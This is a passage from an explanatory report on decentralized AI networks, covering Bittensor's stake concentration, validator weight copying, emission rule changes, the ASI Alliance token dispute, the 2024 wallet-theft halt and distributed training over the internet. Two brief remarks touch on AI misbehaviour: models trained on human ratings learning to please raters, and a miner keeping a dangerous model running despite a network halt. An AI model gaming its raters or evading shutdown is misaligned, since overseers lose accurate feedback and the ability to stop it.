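In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake, so a small group could have set the benchmark for every miner.

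Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, a decentralized AI company with an interest in how Bittensor compares with its rivals. But their data came from public blockchain records, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

The percentages exaggerate the concentration somewhat, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who don't need much stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. If *n* people hold equal amounts, the index is 1/*n*. The median subnet scored 0.089, about the same as if 11 people held equal stakes.

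Other token holders, called delegators, can stake their tokens with a validator and move them away if they notice it cheating. But one person can own several wallets, so there may be even fewer independent decision-makers than wallets. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, so the danger was greatest on small, new ones.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts at the 88th percentile, so wallets with more would gain no extra influence. On the historical data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to around 20%, and the result held for daily, weekly and monthly records.

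A large holder could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets. The historical data can't show how often this would happen, because nobody had a reason to do it at the time. On a network that allows anonymous accounts, a cap would probably work only if extra wallets were expensive.

### Whether better miners earned more

Lui and Sun also tested whether miners who performed better earned more. They measured a miner's performance by its "trust" score from the blockchain. Across subnets, the correlation between trust and reward was about 0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between a miner's own stake and its reward was higher, at 0.50 to 0.80. They concluded that rewards depended heavily on stake and only weakly on quality.

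This is weaker evidence than it appears, because trust does not measure quality. According to Bittensor's definition, it is the part of a miner's total score that remains after clipping:

trust = total after clipping / total before clipping

In the first case of the worked example, miner 1 has a trust of 100%, and miner 2 has 0.1 / 0.38, or 26%. If every validator scored a third miner at 0.01, that miner would also have a trust of 100%, because the validators agreed, but it would earn almost nothing. Trust would therefore predict pay poorly even if every validator judged perfectly.

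Miners' high pay probably caused some of their high stakes, because successful miners receive more tokens and can keep them staked. The formula for a miner's pay includes the validators' stakes but not the miner's own. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95, as expected, because the formula pays them in proportion to their stake.

A better test would have independent judges rate the miners' work without knowing how much each miner had earned. Lui and Sun's data contain no such ratings. Their study gives good evidence that a few wallets could have controlled the rewards, but little evidence about whether those wallets rewarded bad work.

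Their proposals for linking pay to performance have the same problem. One would base part of each miner's pay directly on trust. In their tests, this raised the correlation between trust and reward by as much as 0.36, but it would also pay miners for being uncontroversial. Bittensor could no longer adopt this proposal as written, because it has stopped calculating trust for miners.

### Validators who copied scores

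Testing miners costs money, and validators' scores have usually been public. A validator could skip the tests and submit the stake-weighted median of everyone else's scores. Honest validators' scores differ slightly from the median, so some get clipped. The copier avoids most of this clipping because its scores match the median almost exactly.

Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that many large validators copied other validators' weights and earned more per token staked than any single honest validator. Copying also threatens the quality of the work. If most validators copy, only a few test the miners, and the copiers amplify any mistakes those few make. Bad miners then keep their places for longer, and good new miners take longer to gain recognition.

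The Opentensor Foundation, which helped run the network, analyzed the problem in a 2024 working paper, *Weight Copying in Bittensor*, and proposed a method called commit-reveal. Each validator first sends the blockchain a scrambled version of its scores. It later reveals the scores, and the blockchain checks that they match the scrambled version. Until then, a copier can see only old scores, which will be wrong if the miners' performance has changed.

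The paper tested this on about two days of data from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added an imaginary validator that held 5% of the stake on each subnet and always copied the latest public median. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's return below that of the median validator. On the other 10, copying still paid at least as well as honest work even when the delay was close to a day.

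The delay also didn't give copiers a reason to quit on any of the 30 subnets. A validator usually keeps 18% of what its delegators earn, so a copier would earn more by delegating its tokens to an honest validator only if its own return fell below 82% of the median, which never happened. The comparison left out the cost of testing miners, which only the honest validators had to pay.

Longer delays also hurt new miners. A new miner can't earn recognition while its scores are sealed, and it has a limited period to prove itself before the network can remove it. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* advises subnet owners to extend that period to match the delay.

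Two months later, the companion paper *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed an additional method called liquid alpha. For each miner separately, it changes how quickly bonds respond to new scores, so that validators who notice an improvement early get more of the reward. In a simulation where one miner suddenly got much better, this cut the copier's pay by about a quarter. When the improvement was small, the cut was only 6%, and after eight rounds the method began to help the copier. On historical data from eight subnets, it shortened the delay needed to make copying unprofitable, in two cases from 15 rounds to 7.

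A newer version of commit-reveal encrypts the scores for several rounds. It launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, from the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, said this version and a later update to Yuma Consensus were already reducing the copiers' advantage. That is plausible, but the simulations were less encouraging, and subnets differ a lot in how quickly their miners change.

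Bittensor says commit-reveal makes copying impossible, but on the same page accepts that nothing can prevent it where the ranking of miners hardly changes. It advises designing tasks that require continual improvement. This suits a contest to build a better model, but is less suitable for a service such as file storage, whose customers mainly want the same reliable work every day.

### Dynamic TAO and the rules that followed

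Yuma Consensus divides money within a subnet. The 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet got until February 13, 2025, when Bittensor introduced Dynamic TAO, which uses a market to set the amounts instead. Lui and Sun's data end the day before because of this change.

Under Dynamic TAO, each subnet has its own token, known as alpha. People buy it with TAO from a pool that holds both. In the original design, the price was the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of alpha. If a pool held 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, one alpha cost 0.1 TAO. Each purchase added TAO and removed alpha, which raised the price. Earlier documentation from Bittensor gives the rule for dividing new TAO among subnets:

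subnet's share = price of its token / sum of all subnets' token prices

If there were three subnets with token prices of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 TAO, they would get 50%, 30% and 20%.

The market lets any token holder help decide which subnets deserve money, and people who back a useless one can lose their investment. But a high token price does not mean a subnet has customers. Dynamic TAO also changed what counts as stake within a subnet, which is now the subnet's own alpha plus, at a reduced weight, TAO staked on the network as a whole. Lui and Sun expected this change to affect concentration and called for a new study, so their figures are best read as describing the old system.

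The network has since changed how it divides money among subnets several times.

| In force from | What determined a subnet's share |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The price of its token |
| November 2025 | How much TAO people were moving into it, after withdrawals |
| May 2026 | The same, minus the network's own contributions |
| June 2026 | Token price again, reduced if the subnet withheld miners' pay |
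| July 2026 | The same, with much less for subnets below a threshold |

Each change responded to a way of earning rewards without doing better work. In arguing for the November 2025 change, Bittensor said that a subnet could collect large rewards while its backers were leaving, because a token's price reflects all the money that has flowed in over time. Measuring the flow of money addressed this, but the network itself sometimes buys subnets' tokens. TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* explains that these purchases looked just like real demand.

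Subtracting the network's purchases still left a loophole for anyone who owned several subnets. According to TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*, an owner could buy one subnet's token to collect the extra rewards, then sell it and move the money to another of their subnets. By the time the money returned to the first subnet, the earlier sale had little effect on the formula. In June 2026 the network tried to close this loophole by going back to basing rewards on prices, the measure it had dropped seven months earlier.

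The July change was a response to idle subnets. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) admitted that "a subnet nobody uses still collects a slice of every block". The upgrade introduced a gate, which multiplies a subnet's share *s* by

1 / (1 + (θ / s)³)

where θ is the threshold. A subnet exactly at the threshold keeps half of its share, one at twice the threshold keeps 89%, and one at half the threshold keeps 11%. The network then scales the results up so that they add to 100%. In Bittensor's own projection, the top eight subnets' share of new TAO rose from 32.8% to 52.7%, while the 94 subnets below the threshold went from 38.4% to 12.5%.

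The gate makes it less profitable to own a subnet that does nothing. It also gives more money to subnets whose tokens are already expensive, on the assumption that the market has identified the useful ones. Such frequent changes give a good deal of power to whoever controls the network's upgrades.

### Where the money went in 2026

More recently, a lot of the money never reached miners. When validators assign miners' pay to the subnet owner's account, the network withholds it, a practice known as miner burn. On July 27, 2026, 35 of the 128 subnets withheld all of their miners' pay and another 32 withheld part of it, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)*. The average subnet withheld about 43%.

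Some of this burning may be justified, since a subnet whose miners do poor work should arguably pay them nothing. An owner might also burn tokens to limit the supply and support the price. Whatever the reason, more than a quarter of the subnets were paying no miners at all, although their validators and owners could still earn. The 43% average counts every subnet equally, so the share of total miner pay withheld could be quite different. Since June, subnets that burn miners' pay have received less new TAO.

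Another large part goes to people who stake TAO on the network as a whole. In July 2026 they were receiving about 983 TAO a day, worth $185,000. Bittensor's *v441 upgrade* put this at 26% of all new emissions. They supply capital and choose which validators to support, but they don't have to test a miner or produce anything.

At the price implied by those figures, the roughly 3,600 TAO created each day were worth about $60 million a quarter. Wu put the whole network's revenue from customers at $43 million in the first quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and TAO's price moves a lot, but it suggests that some subnets sell things people want and that the network still relied heavily on new tokens.

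### Agreement as a proxy for quality

Bittensor's difficulties illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Useful work is hard to measure, so the network pays for something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. Companies face the same problem when they train AI models on human ratings and get models that are good at pleasing the raters.

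Bittensor bases rewards on a series of proxies for good work. For example, a person who wants a summary cares whether it is accurate and clear, but the validator's test might check whether it resembles a reference summary. A miner could learn to imitate the reference while leaving out an important fact. Yuma Consensus then checks whether validators agree about the test results, but they may agree simply because they all run the test that the subnet's owner gave them. Finally, the token's price determines how much money there is to divide, and traders may know nothing about the summaries.

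The proxies work better when validators can check the result. On Foundry's subnet for predicting the S&P 500, everyone can eventually see where the index ended up, so honest validators have good reason to agree. Training subnets can check whether a miner's contribution reduces a model's errors, as Templar does with its scoring system, Gauntlet. Even then, the proxies work only if validators do the checking and the measure matches what people want from the finished product.

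*Weight Copying in Bittensor* suggests two ways to improve matters when there is less to check. One is to mix in occasional test jobs with known answers. If one job in 50 is a test, the penalty for failing it has to be about 50 times what a validator gains by cheating on one job. The tests must look like ordinary work, and somebody has to write them and keep the answers secret, so the network again has to rely on a trusted party.

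The other is peer prediction, which pays validators for agreeing with each other only when the agreement carries information. In a simple version, two validators each receive

(agreement on the same miner's work) − (agreement on different miners' work)

If two validators call everything good, they agree completely in both comparisons and earn 1 − 1 = 0. They earn more if their opinions rise and fall together with the work they are judging. This would discourage lazy agreement, though they could still profit by coordinating on something irrelevant, such as the length of an answer.

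Under the payment rule in Bittensor's August 2026 documentation, validators still earn more when their scores are close to the stake-weighted median. Null Consensus, which Bittensor lists as an upcoming option for subnets, would rely on stake even more, because the validator with the most stake would determine the miners' pay. In the worked example, three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. The largest validator's scores alone would give 90% of the miners' pay to miner 1, even though the other two, with 60% of the stake between them, preferred miner 2. Validators would earn in proportion to their stake whatever scores they submitted, so they would gain nothing by copying each other, but the formula would also no longer pay them to test the miners.

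## Who held control in the ASI Alliance and Bittensor

Yuma Consensus limits what a minority of Bittensor's validators can do, but it doesn't limit the people who can replace it. Crypto AI projects usually leave some powers outside rules like these. Somebody holds the keys to the treasury, and somebody may be able to install new software or stop the blockchain. These powers are easy to overlook while everyone agrees, so emergencies and disputes are the best tests of the promise that nobody is in charge.

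A thief emptied Bittensor users' wallets in July 2024, and one of the project's most prominent developers quit in a dispute in April 2026. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which combined the tokens of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, had a dispute that reached a federal court.

### How three tokens became one

The three projects announced their merger in March 2024 and set out the terms in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). Fetch.ai's token, FET, would become the shared token and be renamed ASI. Fetch.ai would create another 1.478 billion tokens, enough to swap for SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean Protocol's OCEAN. Holders would receive a fixed 0.433350 ASI per AGIX or 0.433226 ASI per OCEAN, with no deadline for swapping. Existing FET would then make up about 44% of the total supply.

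The Alliance didn't create a new smart contract, and most exchanges kept listing the token as FET rather than under its new name, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

The announcement said that all three projects would put the merger to their communities. Fetch.ai held three votes, with results in Valopers' *ASI-01*, *ASI-02* and *ASI-03* (all 2024).

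| Question | Voting dates | Turnout | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn FET into ASI | April 2–7, 2024 | 44.81% | 99.81% |
| Merge AGIX into it | April 8–13, 2024 | 43.79% | 99.55% |
| Merge OCEAN into it | April 8–13, 2024 | 43.74% | 99.75% |

The turnout figures imply that about 552 million FET, a little under half of the total supply, were eligible to vote. The 247.5 million tokens in the first vote were about a fifth of the total supply. Each vote needed a turnout of 40%, and the vote on OCEAN exceeded that minimum by about 21 million tokens. Opposition never reached 0.5%, so low turnout was a greater threat to the merger than votes against it.

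All three were text proposals, which record what voters want without changing any code. After voters approved them, the projects' leaders still had to carry out the merger.

SingularityNET also held a vote, which required a supermajority. Ocean held none, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Three-Body Problem* (2024). When the Alliance announced the merger's approval in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), it named only the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities as having voted.

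According to a post on the website of the crypto exchange Binance, Ocean had nothing to ask its holders because it had already given up control over how many OCEAN could exist. That explains why Ocean had no code to change, but its holders still had no say in the exchange rate or in whether their project should join the alliance.

OCEAN holders had one protection that FET holders lacked. If they disliked the rate, they could keep their OCEAN, which remained valid, whereas FET holders on the losing side had to accept the new tokens.

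### What the members kept for themselves

The Alliance had a governing council of four. Fetch.ai founder Humayun Sheikh was chairman, and SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel was chief executive. Ocean's founders, Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy, held the other two seats. ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* assigned the council to monitor and guide the merged token's network.

Under the proposed rules, admitting another project, creating more tokens or changing the council's constitution required two-thirds of the council and a majority of the token holders' votes. Each of the three foundations then had to ratify the decision. The council had four members, so a two-thirds vote required three of them, and Ocean's two founders could block any of these changes by voting together.

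But the rules didn't cover the money each member already had. The foundations kept their own leaders, staff and token treasuries, and the March announcement said that each was "still free to do as they like". So although Ocean needed other people's consent to bring a fourth project into the Alliance, the council had no say over what Ocean did with its own tokens.

In April 2024, the law firm Mayer Brown warned that the Alliance's council and the foundations owed token holders no fiduciary duty, unlike a company's directors, who are legally obliged to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders. It also warned that the people who hold the keys to a DAO's multisig may have no legal duty to follow the DAO's votes. The firm asked how each foundation would recognize its own stakeholders once they had all swapped their tokens for the same new one.

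### Where 661 million OCEAN went

In May 2023, a year before the merger, Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, and placed them in a multisig wallet "for community incentives". It sent another 77.8 million to a multisig belonging to oceanDAO, which had handed out grants. ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* takes these figures from a technical note that Ocean published at the time. After these transfers, Ocean renounced ownership of the token's contract. Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token* describes this as renouncing "all control" over the contract and says it left the community with full autonomy to use the token.

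After the OCEAN token contract was renounced in May 2023, nobody could create more OCEAN, but existing tokens could still be spent. The people who could sign for the multisig still controlled about half of all the OCEAN that would ever exist.

The three founding members wrote in a joint "vision paper" in April 2024 that these tokens, around 700 million OCEAN, were set aside for community incentives and would still fund rewards after the merger. This also mattered to FET holders, because about half of the 611 million new tokens intended for OCEAN holders corresponded to this pool, and releasing tokens slowly as rewards lowers the price much less than releasing them all at once.

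In late June 2025, oceanDAO moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a newly formed entity in the Cayman Islands. Pon was its only director and one of several people who held keys to its wallets. On July 1 it swapped 661,218,319 OCEAN at the fixed rate:

661,218,319 × 0.433226 ≈ 286.46 million FET

The swap turned 47% of all OCEAN into 11% of all FET. According to the ASI Alliance note, Ocean has published a post acknowledging the swap, the Cayman entity and Pon's position.

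Unchained reported that Bubblemaps, a firm that traces crypto transactions, tracked the 286 million FET on the blockchain and valued them at $191 million. The holders split the tokens among different addresses. By October 14 they had sent nearly 270 million, worth $120 million, to the exchange Binance or to a dealer that arranges large private trades.

On October 9, Ocean resigned from the Alliance with immediate effect and withdrew its directors. It gave financial reasons, saying that it had secured funding for future development and would use some of the profits from spin-off companies to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens, reducing the supply. The Alliance replied that "transitions are natural".

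The people with the most to lose had no signing power. By October, holders had swapped about 81% of all OCEAN for FET. Even excluding the community pool, they had swapped nearly two-thirds of the remaining OCEAN. Many of the people the rewards were meant for therefore stood to lose if a large sale pushed down the price of FET. They could complain or sell, but the Alliance could not point to any vote, on-chain or elsewhere, in which they had been consulted.

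The episode is also a fair test of the claim that open records let outsiders check on insiders. Bubblemaps was able to use the records to follow the tokens, but the public accusations came more than three months after the swap, when most of the FET had already moved. The records also didn't show who had signed. In one of the posts collected by Bubblemaps (2025), Sheikh offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify oceanDAO's signatories and their connections to Ocean.

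### Fetch Compute v. Pon

On October 24, 2025, the news site Cointelegraph posted that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute. But on November 4, Fetch.ai's company Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York, *Fetch Compute, Inc. v. Pon*, case number 1:25-cv-9210. They sued Ocean's foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, Bruce Pon, Trent McConaghy and Christina Pon.

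The plaintiffs allege that Ocean misled them about who controlled the community tokens. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* reports their claim that Ocean had described OceanDAO as "fully decentralized and autonomous", with smart contracts that would pay out the tokens as rewards. They say the FET and AGIX communities voted for the merger because of that description. They allege that a small group then took the tokens, swapped them and sold about 263 million FET, more than 10% of the tokens in circulation, which pushed down the price. Their claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. They want damages and an order making the defendants give up their gains.

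Ocean denies wrongdoing. Its foundation's lawyer, Preston Byrne, told CryptoSlate that the suit "seems designed for consumption on social media". Ocean argued in public posts that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, an independent entity that never signed the merger agreement and owes the Alliance nothing. Pon also rejected the accusation that dividing the treasury among 30 wallets was wrong.

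According to BeInCrypto, Ocean claimed that the merger agreement required Fetch.ai to put another 110.9 million FET into the bridge, the contract through which people swap OCEAN for FET. Fetch.ai manages this bridge. About 270 million OCEAN remained in October 2025, and swapping all of them would take about 117 million FET. If Ocean is right and the bridge ran short, Fetch.ai would have had the power to leave the remaining OCEAN holders without the exchange they had been promised.

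The two sides' figures for the proceeds are also hard to reconcile. Ocean says that Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million for its community. If it sold 263 million FET for that amount, it received less than 9 cents per token. But on October 21 a wallet linked to Ocean sent Binance 16.05 million FET worth $4.19 million, or about 26 cents each. Perhaps Ocean Expeditions hadn't sold all the tokens it moved, since a transfer to an exchange doesn't prove a sale, or perhaps it sold some at a deep discount.

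The court had not reached these questions by the spring of 2026. In February the co-founders and an associated crypto organization asked Judge Dale E. Ho to dismiss the case, arguing that a Manhattan court has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over a decentralized organization. In May, Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* still listed that request as the latest step. The fraud accusations remain unproven. The jurisdiction argument is an example of the "liability vacuum" that Mafrur warned about, since part of the defense is that OceanDAO's decentralization puts it outside the court's jurisdiction.

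Whichever side is right, a small number of people could move 47% of all OCEAN, and a court was the only outside body that could make them explain themselves. The plaintiffs say insiders took tokens that a community was supposed to govern. If Ocean is right, the tokens lawfully belonged to an entity with one director and a few key holders, whom the token holders had no evident way to replace.

Goertzel said he had been "very unpleasantly surprised" by some of Ocean's actions, and that the Alliance would continue. The members had merged little apart from the token, and this loose structure left Ocean free to sell and let the others continue without Ocean.

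### The July 2024 halt

At 7:06 p.m. UTC on July 2, 2024, someone began moving TAO out of other people's Bittensor wallets. At 7:26, Bittensor's Opentensor Foundation noticed an unusual volume of transfers. At 7:41, it put the blockchain's validators behind a firewall and switched the network into "safe mode", which prevented other computers from connecting and stopped all transactions. *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (The Block, 2024) reports these times from the foundation's post-mortem.

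The thief took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. The foundation found no flaw in the blockchain and traced the theft to a fake version of Bittensor's software, numbered 6.12.2. Users had downloaded it between May 22 and May 29 from PyPI, a public library of Python software. When they later staked or transferred tokens, they had to unlock their private keys, and the fake software sent those keys to the thief.

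Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* noted that it wasn't yet clear how the fake version had got into the library. A few days later, *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by the Bittensor developer Manifold, attributed it to leaked PyPI login details. The attacker had changed only the file that handles wallets.

The thief had the real keys, so each theft carried a valid signature, and the blockchain had no rule to distinguish it from an ordinary payment by the owner. Stopping everyone's transactions was crude, but it's hard to think of anything else that would have worked within 35 minutes, and a vote would certainly have taken longer.

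The halt probably saved people a lot of money, though it is hard to say how much. Rekt, a site that reports on crypto hacks, says the thefts took place over about three hours, which doesn't fit the foundation's timeline. ZachXBT, an independent investigator, suspected they were linked to the theft of more than 28,000 TAO, then worth $11.2 million, from one holder on June 1. If the same person was responsible, the biggest victim lost their tokens a month before the halt.

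The protection also harmed honest users. TAO fell 15% to around $230, and people who kept tokens in their own wallets couldn't move them to an exchange to sell. Transactions were still frozen on July 4 while the foundation reviewed its code. Users could protest but couldn't get around the firewall.

Others besides the foundation could intervene. Manifold and the team behind wTAO, a version of the token for use on Ethereum, trapped some of the stolen money at the bridge between the two blockchains and stopped the thief from using the bridge again. The bridge was therefore a second place where a few people could decide whose transfers went through.

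Rekt wrote that the quick response may have prevented further losses but also exposed how much central control the team had over a supposedly decentralized network. Both points seem right. In July 2024 Bittensor had a working off-switch, which is reassuring to anyone worried that a decentralized AI network couldn't be shut down. But the team's control also meant that a government wanting to freeze the network would have known whom to order to do it.

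However, the switch only put a firewall around the blockchain, which stopped payments but didn't turn off the miners' own computers, where the AI ran. A long halt would stop miners from collecting or spending their rewards, and many would presumably give up. But a miner with another source of income, or a reason to keep a dangerous model running, could ignore the halt.

### Three keys for every upgrade

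Unlike a halt, an upgrade can change the rules permanently. On Bitcoin, new software takes effect only if enough of the people running the network choose to install it. Bittensor uses the Substrate blockchain framework, in which an authorized upgrade replaces the rules on every computer in the network at once. Anyone who objects can sell their tokens or try to persuade others to start a rival network under the old rules.

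According to The Block, three people known as the triumvirate managed the multisig that authorized Bittensor's upgrades as of April 2026. Bittensor presented this as distributed governance. If the multisig requires only two of the three signatures, two people can change the network's rules.

Requiring several signatures spreads power only if the signers decide independently. Three signers who all follow the same person give no more protection than one. The blockchain records only their signatures, so it can't show whether they decided independently.

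Upgrades have large effects on people's incomes. Bittensor has repeatedly changed its emission rules, and a subnet's owner can lose most of its income after such a change without doing anything different.

### Covenant AI's exit

Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor. Templar trained language models, Basilica supplied computing power and Grail refined models after their initial training. Templar produced Covenant-72B, the network's best-known achievement. On April 9, 2026, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor.

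Dare called the claim that no single entity controls the network "a lie". He said Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had effective control over the triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked, "without process and without consensus". Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant in four ways. Steeves responded to each accusation the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

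| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets. | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affected emissions as any sale does. |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting "genuine, honest criticism", then restored the power. |
| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete without any process. | He wasn't sure what this meant. |
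| He used large, visible token sales to apply pressure. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he can't avoid being noticed. |

Steeves's explanation of the emissions fits the rules at the time, which counted withdrawals against a subnet. His sales took TAO out, so the formula would have reduced Covenant's share automatically. He said he had sold because the subnets weren't running and were withholding nearly all of their miners' pay. If so, the loss fell mainly on Covenant, as the owner, and on the validators, because the miners were already getting almost nothing.

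Steeves wrote, "I don't have any privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have." Even if that is formally true, sales by a co-founder with a large investment can affect a subnet's income much more than a normal holder's sales can, and other people may sell too because they assume he knows something. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, Fish, who owns another Bittensor subnet, said that Steeves had sold roughly 5% of his tokens and that Dare's reaction was out of all proportion. Steeves's own figure was less than 1%, but both may be right, because Fish's figure is a share of the tokens Steeves held and Steeves's is a share of everything he had invested.

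In the moderation dispute, Steeves admitted the act but disagreed about whether it was fair. His power to do it came from the community's chat server, which no token vote governs. That power is minor compared with rewriting the blockchain, but control over which posts stayed up mattered because Dare's investors read those channels.

The Block noted that Steeves didn't say whether he controlled the triumvirate, which was the central charge against him. His first denial is also incomplete, because a single holder who can't suspend emissions alone could still do so if two signers cooperated on an upgrade that changed how the network calculates them. There is no evidence that this happened to Covenant. But the denial would be much stronger if the three signers published how they make decisions and showed a case where they had overruled Steeves.

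### The sale of 37,000 TAO

Covenant's founder, Dare, made the accusations harder to take seriously by selling subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. TAO Daily found two main transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. Many people in the community called the sale a rug pull, in which a project's insiders sell their holdings and leave everyone else with tokens worth far less.

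A sale like this hurts the remaining holders because of how the pools work. Take the earlier example of a pool with 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, where one alpha costs 0.1 TAO. A simple pool sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant:

1,000 × 10,000 = 800 × 12,500

If the owner sells 2,500 alpha, they receive 200 TAO, and the pool then holds 12,500 alpha and 800 TAO. The price drops to 800 / 12,500 = 0.064 TAO, so everyone else's alpha loses 36% of its value, and anyone who sells later gets even less. Selling first is therefore a large advantage, and the person about to make the announcement is best placed to do it.

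TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, recovered to $294 and then dropped to about $262, more than 22% below its starting price. Subnet tokens lost an estimated total of over $300 million in value, about 30 times the size of Dare's sale. Most of that loss came from other people valuing the tokens less. The announcement and the sale came too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed.

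The sale is poor evidence of Dare's motives and no evidence of whether the accusations were true. Someone planning to leave with the money would have sold at once, and so would someone who sincerely believed that one man controlled the network. TAO Daily, a site devoted to Bittensor, reported that even harsh critics of the exit thought the governance concerns had some validity, though most of them believed Dare should have pressed for reform from inside.

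Fish added that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, handed them over to Dare, found developers for the work and given Dare Templar's owner key for free. Fish was defending Steeves's generosity, but the account also means that Steeves, one of the network's founders, had started two of the three subnets in its flagship project and chosen who would run them.

Dare also held a good deal of control. Covenant's three subnets were an independent center of power within Bittensor, as advocates of decentralization would want, but Covenant set the rules on them, and its miners and investors had no vote on whether it should leave. Many of them learned of the decision when the price fell.

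### Lock-based subnet ownership

Steeves responded by proposing to change subnet ownership. When Bittensor introduced Dynamic TAO in 2025, it had planned to let holders of a subnet's alpha elect the team that manages its settings, but it postponed this to give owners more control early on. Steeves suggested reviving the plan so that alpha holders could choose new managers for Covenant's three subnets, which he hoped would become the first to run "headless".

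On the evening of Dare's announcement, Steeves also wrote that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership". Under this plan, a team would own a subnet by locking up its tokens for a long time. If the team began to unlock them, investors would see it early enough to sell before the team did. Investors could also move their support to another team or an AI agent, which would take over the subnet.

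In the example above, the other holders could have sold while alpha still cost 0.1 TAO, and the owner would have received the lower price. An owner who knows this has less reason to leave suddenly. The plan could also hurt honest owners, since a team that unlocks tokens to pay its staff could set off a rush to sell.

Both proposals give more say to people with more tokens. If the large holders in a subnet can elect its managers, the concentration of stake that Lui and Sun measured on the old system would affect who runs the subnet as well as who gets paid. A wealthy investor could also offer to lock up more tokens than the people who built the subnet. That may be acceptable for a business, but it gives ordinary users little control.

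The announced plan dealt with subnets, but Dare's main complaint was about the network as a whole. Locking up an owner's tokens protects investors if another owner leaves as Dare did, but it doesn't change who signs the upgrades. An owner who locked up tokens for years would depend even more on those signers, because leaving in protest would take much longer.

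## How capable the models trained over the internet are

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that strangers can train a large language model together over the internet. On standard tests it does about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, but anyone can still download the model.

To compete with the big AI companies, a training network needs a very large supply of chips and a way to train over slow connections. Engineers have made much more progress on the second.

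### Why slow links block ordinary training

A language model learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. In a data center, many chips train copies of the model on different pieces of text at the same time. After every step, they exchange gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how each parameter should change, and average them to keep the copies identical. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so a large model's gradient is an enormous file.

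Data centers move these files over very fast cables, whereas a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving one gradient, at 32 bits per number, would take

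2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training the model took about 235,000 of these exchanges, so the run would last around 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the model could have at most about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of its actual number.

A network can get around this by exchanging updates less often, by making each update smaller, or both.

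### DiLoCo and local steps

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each machine starts a round with the same copy of the model, θ, and trains it alone for *H* steps on its own text. Machine *r* ends up with a slightly different copy, θᵣ, and sends out the difference:

dᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Researchers call dᵣ a pseudo-gradient, because the network treats it like a gradient although it sums up many steps. The network averages the differences into d̄ and updates the shared model with

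m ← βm + d̄

θ ← θ − α(d̄ + βm)

Here α sets the size of the update. The term *m*, called momentum, accumulates updates from earlier rounds. It keeps the model moving in directions common to recent rounds, which smooths out the noise in any single round.

The copies of the model diverge while the machines train separately, so the final model differs from one trained the ordinary way. The DiLoCo paper found that machines could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

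Training becomes less efficient as the number of machines grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data center to produce an equally good model.

### Making each update smaller

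Even with DiLoCo, each machine sends one number per parameter at every exchange. Quantization rounds these numbers so that each takes fewer bits. For example, using 8 bits per number instead of 32 leaves only 256 possible values but makes the data sent four times smaller.

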